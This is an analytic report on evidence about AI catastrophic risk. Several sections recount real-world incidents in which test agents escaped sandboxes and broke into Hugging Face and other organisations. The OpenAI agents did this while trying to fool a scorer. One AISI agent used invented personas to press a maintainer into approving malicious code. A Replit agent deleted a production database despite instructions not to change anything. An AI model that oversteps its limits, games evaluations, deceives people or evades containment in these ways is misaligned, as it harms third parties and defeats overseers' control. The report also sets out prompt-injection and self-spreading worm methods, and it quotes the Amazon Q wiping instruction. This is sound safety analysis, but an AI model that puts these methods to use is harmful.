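The gains are larger on tasks that people can do at a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of the laboratory study's, though the two studies measured different things. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. People evidently missed much of what the models could offer, but they may get more from them with practice.

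Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill for that step, but would first have to get access to one.

Nobody appears to have completed a physical laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection ran a small planning exercise, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either its new model, Beam, or the existing Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and an expert scored the plans on 14 criteria. Nobody tested whether the plans would work. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score, which left about ten points among everyone else in the group. An average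 would describe hardly any of them, and it takes only one unusually able person to carry out an attack. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November 2026.

### What the developers concluded

Developers have generally been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution. At that level, a model could meaningfully help novices cause severe harm. The rating is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because their interval extends to 2.62 and so doesn't rule out meaningful help.

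Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. The old definition covered helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. After the change, which Anthropic called a clarification, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

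In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, as a CB-1 model. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description sounds closer to the old definition of CB-2 than to the new one, since a model can greatly help specialists without being able to replace them.

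According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic was less sure about people with undergraduate-level knowledge, finding it "difficult to say" whether they could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. Treating a model as CB-1 is therefore partly a decision to apply strict safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

The September 2026 judgements were similar. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CB-1 protections and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialised expertise that CB-2 requires. MCNAIR independently assessed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and pointed out how much it depended on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model.

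Studies of novices, including Hong and colleagues' trial, can't refute Anthropic's claim about well-resourced attackers, who may already have the laboratory, staff and money that a chatbot can't supply. The claim is also about Mythos 5 without safeguards, so its importance depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

### Turning a jailbreak into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate this risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. In the paper's example, a hypothetical company has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that its safeguards slow access to this help enough to keep the risk below the limit.

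The company first pays a red team, people who try to break its safeguards, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how long each additional answer takes them and adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. The resulting curve shows how long an attacker would spend evading safeguards to get any given number of answers.

The next step is to estimate how a person's chance of success grows with the time they invest, first with no model and then with an unguarded one. Safeguards stretch the second curve. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers, which would take 30 days with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. The attacker then needs 90 days to get as far as an unguarded model would have taken them in 30. If *r* is the number of requests, *Q* the number a person makes per day and *E*(*r*) the time spent on evasion, then

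*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Many people would give up before the end, so the calculation also includes a distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, *f*(*t*). The added risk is

*U* = *aD* ∫ [*p*_guarded(*t*) − *p*_none(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model contains the curve for the unguarded model, which appears to be a misprint.)

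Here is an example with invented numbers. Fifty people a year attempt an attack, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. Four in five give up after three months, and the rest give up after twelve. The safeguards triple the time the work takes, so twelve months of effort with the guarded model achieves as much as four months with the unguarded one.

| | Chance of success after 3 months | After 12 months | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
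|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| Unguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.14 | 140 |
| Guarded model | 0 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 20 |

The unguarded model adds 130 expected deaths a year and the guarded one adds ten. A universal jailbreak that made every later request take almost no effort would raise the guarded model's figure back towards 140.

### Which numbers are guesses

Experts have to estimate most of the inputs, including how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without AI. They also estimate the unguarded model's curve and the number of requests per day, although capability tests can inform those estimates. Only the time needed to evade safeguards is measured directly, and the company still has to extrapolate beyond what the red team did and allow for illegal ways around bans that testers can't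 try.

The number of attempts is hard to estimate from history. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains, people with the motive seldom also have the skill and resources. If only five people a year tried in the example above, every figure for successes and deaths would fall by a factor of ten.

The chance of success without AI matters just as much. If it were 0.2% after twelve months instead of 0.1%, the guarded model would add nothing to it. No red team could determine which figure is right, and a trial would need thousands of participants to distinguish them.

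Forecasters have also tried to link laboratory results to risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the Hong trial found a fivefold gain, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles, but their forecast is still an opinion.

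Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and defend it as better than having no model. That seems fair if a company uses the model to find out which assumptions matter most, but it would be a misuse to quote the final number as proof of safety.

Their example assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful harmful requests a day. That could be roughly right even though Hong and colleagues' participants sent 23 prompts a day, because many of those prompts may have been routine, and participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

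The argument also depends on attacks taking a long time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, because would-be attackers still had months of work to do. A company that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would therefore act in time.

They acknowledge that such a safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A month is probably quick enough to stop a novice who is still learning to grow cells, but far too slow to stop an agent that can finish an attack in an afternoon.

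## What happened when AI agents had real access?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one of its servers to having administrator access to several groups of machines. Nobody had jailbroken them or told them to attack the company. That summer, Anthropic and AISI, the British testing body, also found that agents in their tests had acted against real organisations.

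### A test that OpenAI meant to keep offline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular vulnerability, and the instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that it intended to keep off the open internet. The agents could install software through a shared internal package service.

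OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that protect its commercial products to measure what the models could do when nothing blocked them. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in those products. An internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

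Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

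Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the package service. One left a message there asking for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their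 assigned tasks.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also collected credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers download. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

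### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. By then, all 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators had stopped too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why this happened, but they suspect that an unrelated process shut the agents down. Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

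OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged agents that had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July the company connected the two events, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI therefore played no deliberate part in stopping the attack on Hugging Face.

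Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training had left one another messages in the package service and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

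On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and brought it down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were getting through a different flaw. The fix didn't address the impossible tasks or the agents' habit of looking for a way round them. The managers running incident response also hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating.

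Safeguards also hindered the defenders. To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face needed AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. Scientists who ask about viruses face the same problem of false alarms, but here the delay could have helped an attack that was still going on.

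The investigators' evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact what they published. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught those agents making errors and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. The number of participants is therefore approximate, but the attack isn't in doubt, since Hugging Face reported it before anyone had publicly identified the attacker.

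### A test that Anthropic wrongly believed was offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

In each run, Claude's task was to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But it did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had misunderstood each other. As in OpenAI's test, the usual classifiers and monitoring were off. The models still had their safety training.

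The most serious breach involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website's domain, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued anyway.

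Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's security system removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model's reasoning described publishing the package on the real internet as "NOT okay". The model then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

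In the remaining case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after it worked out that the company was real.

Nobody at Anthropic intervened in any of these runs. The earliest took place in April, and the company didn't find them until 24 July, the day after it started the review and halted its cyber tests. It was able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

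Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That seems fair for the model that stopped, because somebody had given it false information and it corrected the mistake. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and a safe system shouldn't be convinced by that kind of excuse.

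Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The company ran so many tests that even this low rate resulted in three break-ins. The rate is also a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because four of the six runs resulted from the same unlucky choice of company name.

### Tests with the internet deliberately open

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks over 122 runs. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

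Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent's long campaign produced most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, and altered its earlier posts when challenged publicly. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files directly to people, one of whom was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

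On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly concluded it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

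Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. AISI's open internet connection explains at most part of the difference, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and the two used different tasks and a different mix of models.

### An ordinary accident

Agents can also do damage in everyday work, without hacking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. This appears to be the deleted database that Stix and colleagues mention.

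Lemkin said the agent then told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it himself. The agent had been able to delete the data because its access for development work extended to the live database. Replit responded by separating development from the live database. Lemkin had clearly told the agent not to change anything, but that instruction did not remove its ability to do so.

### When people gave the orders

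In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

These operators wanted to do harm, and they had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work to get past a commercial product's safeguards. They also had to check its results, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Most public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic alone.

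GTG-1002 doesn't support the claim that one prompt could cause a catastrophe, because people kept returning to steer the operation. In the 2026 tests, however, the agents received no direction after the original task except messages from one another. OpenAI concludes from its own incident that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. This seems justified, and it removes one reason to think a single instruction couldn't accomplish much.

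The attack on Hugging Face still didn't come from a single prompt. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and let some run for days. Wijk and colleagues think that in trying to cheat, the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time. Their investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have AI agents analyse what the original agents had done. Few people could afford to run anything comparable, but computing is getting cheaper, and one instruction could in principle start many agents.

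### Harm without a jailbreak

The 2026 incidents support the view that how a model is deployed matters more than whether somebody finds a dangerous prompt. The instructions were ordinary test questions. A classifier that searched them for malice would have found only a request to break into a practice target, which the testers had included on purpose. Hugging Face's systems were breached even though nobody appears to have intended harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

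The testers had turned off some of the main safeguards, so these results don't show that safeguards are unimportant. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Both companies have an interest in these conclusions, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary.

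Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. As a crude estimate, it would cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. Seven agents might have achieved nothing, since the attack depended on many agents sharing discoveries. But a single agent found the working credentials and was also the first to find a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers.

The incidents also make jailbreaks look more dangerous, because a malicious customer who defeats a commercial model's safeguards gets a model closer to the ones in these tests. OpenAI's internal research model isn't for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol is, and one Sol agent repeated the attack that let it run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It used a method others had already developed, so its success doesn't show that Sol could have carried out the whole operation.

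### Intended access and actual access

The tests are less reassuring about making agents safe by limiting their access. An agent may reach the internet even if its developer never meant it to.

| Who ran the test | Access the tester intended | What happened | Time before the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software packages through an internal service, with no open internet | Agents broke through the service | Nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face |
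| Anthropic | No internet | The connection was live by mistake | Up to about three months |
| AISI | Open internet, for downloading tools | Agents used it to target people and organisations | Up to three days |

No single precaution would have prevented all of these failures. Anthropic and its partner could probably have discovered theirs by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. That check would have missed the problem at OpenAI, because its sandboxes did block direct connections and the agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it had given them an affordance, the internet, without effectively restricting their permission to use it.

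OpenAI's case is the hardest to fit into the chain of conditions behind a catastrophe. The chain treats a model's abilities and its access as separate links, but an agent that is good enough at finding vulnerabilities can use them to gain more access. An estimate of its access therefore has to include whatever it could obtain by attacking the systems around it, which is much harder to list than the passwords it was given.

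An agent's access also depends on mistakes made by people outside the company running it. The agent that found a way into Hugging Face accounts used credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, including 14 in a single public dataset. OpenAI could not have found these credentials by auditing the passwords it had issued.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, under current systems, AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The evidence supports this for sandboxes that share services with other machines, as OpenAI's did. A computer with no network connection would be a much stronger barrier, but testers would learn less about how an agent behaves in realistic conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have since announced tighter controls and closer monitoring.

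A deployment can still limit the harm after an agent gets further than anyone intended. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the package registry deleted Mythos 5's malicious code, and the open-source maintainer said no. None of these defences depended on OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI containing their agents correctly.

### How far this was from a catastrophe

None of the accounts mentions a death or an injury, and none gives a total for the financial damage. The known harm consists of stolen credentials, some exposed data and a great deal of work for security staff. If cleaning up after the attack on Hugging Face cost $10 million, which is only a guess, that would be 1% of the $1 billion threshold.

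The attack was closer to the Californian definition in other respects. OpenAI's agents appear to have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and to have evaded their developer's control, but they did not cause harm on the scale the definition requires.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get better test scores. Most of what they could reach was no use for that, and several gave up on Hugging Face after finding nothing there that helped. An attacker who wanted to cause damage could have used the same access to destroy data or tamper with software. They might also have been noticed sooner, because deleting files is more conspicuous than reading them, and Hugging Face would presumably have restored much of what it lost.

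The harm also depends on the target. Hugging Face is an important supplier to AI developers, but a day offline wouldn't kill anyone. The agents haven't shown whether they could take over a power grid or a hospital network, where some of the equipment is old, specialised or disconnected from the internet, and none of these tests was designed to find out.

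## Could one text compromise many AI systems at once?

An attacker can do great damage without reaching anything as important as a power grid. If a million agents each lost their owners $1,000, the total would reach the $1 billion threshold, even though no single agent had much access. Of the four readings of the claim, a single input has the most reach in this one, where one hostile text compromises many systems.

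### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

An agent that sorts someone's email receives the owner's request and the emails as one stream of text. The model has to work out which words are instructions and which are only material to read, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In prompt injection, a stranger exploits that mistake by hiding instructions in the material.

The testing company Gray Swan ran a public competition to see how often such attacks work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing message got the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only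 if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of what had happened.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants couldn't adapt an attack partway through a conversation, but they could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

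The success rate of attacks also depends on where the model is working. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that in OpenAI's results, attacks sent directly through chat rarely worked, but those arriving through tools and outside content worked more often.

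### One weakness in many copies

All customers of a commercial model use the same parameters, or one of a few versions, so a text that compromises one copy will probably compromise others in similar settings. An average success rate can hide this. If 20 of 1,000 hostile texts always work on a certain model and the other 980 never do, the average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds one of the 20 can compromise every copy that reads it. Anyone who can buy access to the model can test texts in private and release only the best one. Real attacks are less clear-cut because agents have different tools and instructions, but a low average is still poor protection against an attacker who has tested texts beforehand.

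Some attacks also work across different models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. The competition also produced 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, that worked on none of the closed models. An attacker who wants one text to work on every model therefore has to beat the best-protected ones, which takes more effort.

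Sharing a closed model also makes repairs easier, because one fix by the developer can protect every customer.

A phrase can also trigger behaviour that somebody planted in a model during training, though the cause then lies in the training. A few hundred malicious documents may be enough to plant such behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025).

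### The arithmetic of an outbreak

A hostile text can spread beyond its first readers if an agent that obeys it also copies it into messages or files that other agents read. Security specialists call a program that spreads by copying itself a worm, and they measure its spread the way epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease.

Let *k* be the number of other agents that each compromised agent reaches, and *q* the chance that each of those agents becomes compromised and can pass the text on. One compromised agent then produces *k* × *q* new ones on average. The outbreak can keep growing only if this product is above 1, because below 1 each round of copying is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade on financial markets, uses the same formula. It stresses that the receiving agent has to both follow the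 instructions and pass them on, so *q* is lower than the chance of fooling the agent.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on 1 December 2026, provides some attack success rates to try out. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table assumes that every compromised agent reaches 20 others and that every agent fooled passes the text on.

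| Model | Success within 15 attacks | *k* × *q* with 15 attacks on each agent | Estimated success of one attack | *k* × *q* with one attack on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.46 | 0.16% | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 12.9 | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 18.9 | 17.4% | 3.5 |

With 15 attacks on each agent, the outbreak among Argon agents dies out almost at once. Among Nemotron agents, one compromised agent leads to about 19 more in the first round, 356 in the second, 6,700 in the third, and 127,000 in the fourth, although growth would slow as fewer new agents were left for the text to reach.

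The last two columns matter because a text that reaches each agent once gets one try, not 15. If the attempts are independent and *Q* is the rate within 15 attacks, the rate for one attack is 1 − (1 − *Q*)^(1/15). Independence is only roughly right. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes measured rates for Claude Opus 4.8 of 5.5% within 15 attempts and 0.5% for one, while the formula gives 0.4% for one. With one attack on each agent, Kimi is barely above the threshold, and it would fall below if a few agents obeyed the text but failed to pass it on. All these products are illustrations, because Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeed against a model, not how often they spread.

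An outbreak can die out even above the threshold, because the first few agents may happen to resist. If each compromised agent reaches 20 others and has a 6% chance of compromising each one, it compromises 1.2 others on average, but an outbreak that starts from one agent still dies out about two times in three. An attacker can make an outbreak more likely to survive by starting it in many places.

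Being below the threshold doesn't guarantee safety either, because a popular web page can compromise many agents without spreading from one to another. If 100,000 Argon-based agents read the same page and 2.3% of them obeyed its instructions, the attacker would have compromised 2,300 agents before any copying began. If each compromised agent then compromised 0.46 more on average, copying would add about 2,000 before the outbreak ended.

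### Outbreaks in experiments

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept an album of images they had seen. The researchers added one specially altered image to the albums and watched it spread. In each round, half the agents asked questions and sent images to the other half. If *β* is the chance that a questioner carrying the hostile image passes it on, and *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses it in any round, the share of carriers *c* changes at the rate

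d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

When carriers are rare, their share grows only if *β* is more than twice *γ*, which is the same condition as *k* × *q* > 1. A carrier keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average and asks questions in half of them, so it infects about *β*/(2*γ*) others.

Almost all of the million agents were producing the harmful output before the 32nd round. To save computing power, the researchers had planted the image in 1,024 agents rather than one. Because the spread is exponential, their formula implies that starting from a single agent would have added only about 14 rounds, assuming perfect transmission and no recovery.

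The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model by today's standards, and the researchers had tailored the image to it. When they tried a hostile text instead of an image, no agents became infected. *Agent Smith* is therefore good evidence of how fast something infectious would spread, but it offers little support for the idea that a text could be that infectious.

The Morris II study, also from 2024, did use text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study's controlled test, in which email assistants handled 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. A hostile message could get an assistant to include private information and the hostile instructions in its replies. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an outbreak would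 grow if each compromised assistant wrote to more than five new ones. Nobody had to click on anything, but the assistants had to store incoming mail automatically and look it up when writing. The study showed that such a worm could work, but it did not show that one was spreading through public email.

Researchers have since studied systems closer to the products people use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread without human involvement between different production agent frameworks, the software on which companies build agents. In *AgentWorm* (2026), compromised agents retried with requests framed in different ways, so an agent that resisted at first might comply later. For such a worm, Gray Swan's rate within 15 attacks is more relevant than its rate for one. The worm also persisted across sessions, because the framework loaded certain files at the start of each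 session and the model treated their contents as authoritative.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested AI assistants that each served one simulated person and were linked only by the ordinary documents that people exchanged and asked them to read or write. One hostile document could enter an assistant's memory, get into a report it wrote weeks later, and reach a colleague's assistant through that report. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight assistants.

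The main version of that attack relied on an online service, run by the attacker, to restore the full text. Assistants summarise and paraphrase, which damages a hostile text a little each time they copy it. The assistants had to be able to send documents to the service, so strict limits on outgoing connections would leave the attacker with the version that degrades with each copy. The researchers also optimised the text separately for each model they attacked, so the experiment doesn't show that one text could spread through agents running many different models.

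So far, few recorded attacks have spread themselves. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 incidents involving malicious prompts and classed three as worms, including a demonstration that spread between coding assistants. Real agents can influence one another in large numbers, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were cooperating on similar tasks rather than picking up instructions from a hostile text.

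### The Amazon Q case

In July 2025 a destructive instruction reached a widely installed product without any copying between agents. The product was Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant available as a code editor extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the company's build system held an access token with inappropriate permissions. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in the next version.

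The added code was meant to call the assistant and give it a prompt. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* quotes the instruction to return the system to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) says the targets also included stored data, rented servers and user accounts. The change entered the source code on 13 July and went out to users on 17 July. Security researchers flagged it on 23 July, and Amazon published a clean version the next day.

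PointGuard AI, a security vendor citing the news site TechSpot, says the release exposed nearly one million users. That figure probably counts everyone who had the extension, including some who didn't install that version in the six days before anyone noticed.

Amazon says the code failed because of a syntax error and that the attack affected no customer resources. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) as medium severity and describes the injected code as inert. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* says the intruder reportedly meant the attack as a warning about Amazon's security. The error wasn't a safeguard, even if it was deliberate. The model never received the instruction, so the case doesn't show whether it would have refused.

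To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, if the instruction had worked for 1% of a million users and cost each affected user $100,000 on average, the damage would have been $1 billion. The true figure could have been far lower, because many of those users would have had backups and many would have had no access to anything worth $100,000. But the estimate doesn't depend on a very capable model or a malicious user.

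The case is weaker evidence for the importance of prompts than it looks. Somebody who can put code into an official release can run it on every computer that installs the release, and ordinary code can delete files without an AI model. The intruder could therefore have done the same harm without the prompt, which makes the token the more serious problem. The prompt did give the intruder some advantages. An agent could have searched for whatever each user's credentials allowed it to delete, and a reviewer or virus scanner may be less likely to flag a paragraph of English than a program that erases disks.

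### Who decides how far a text can travel?

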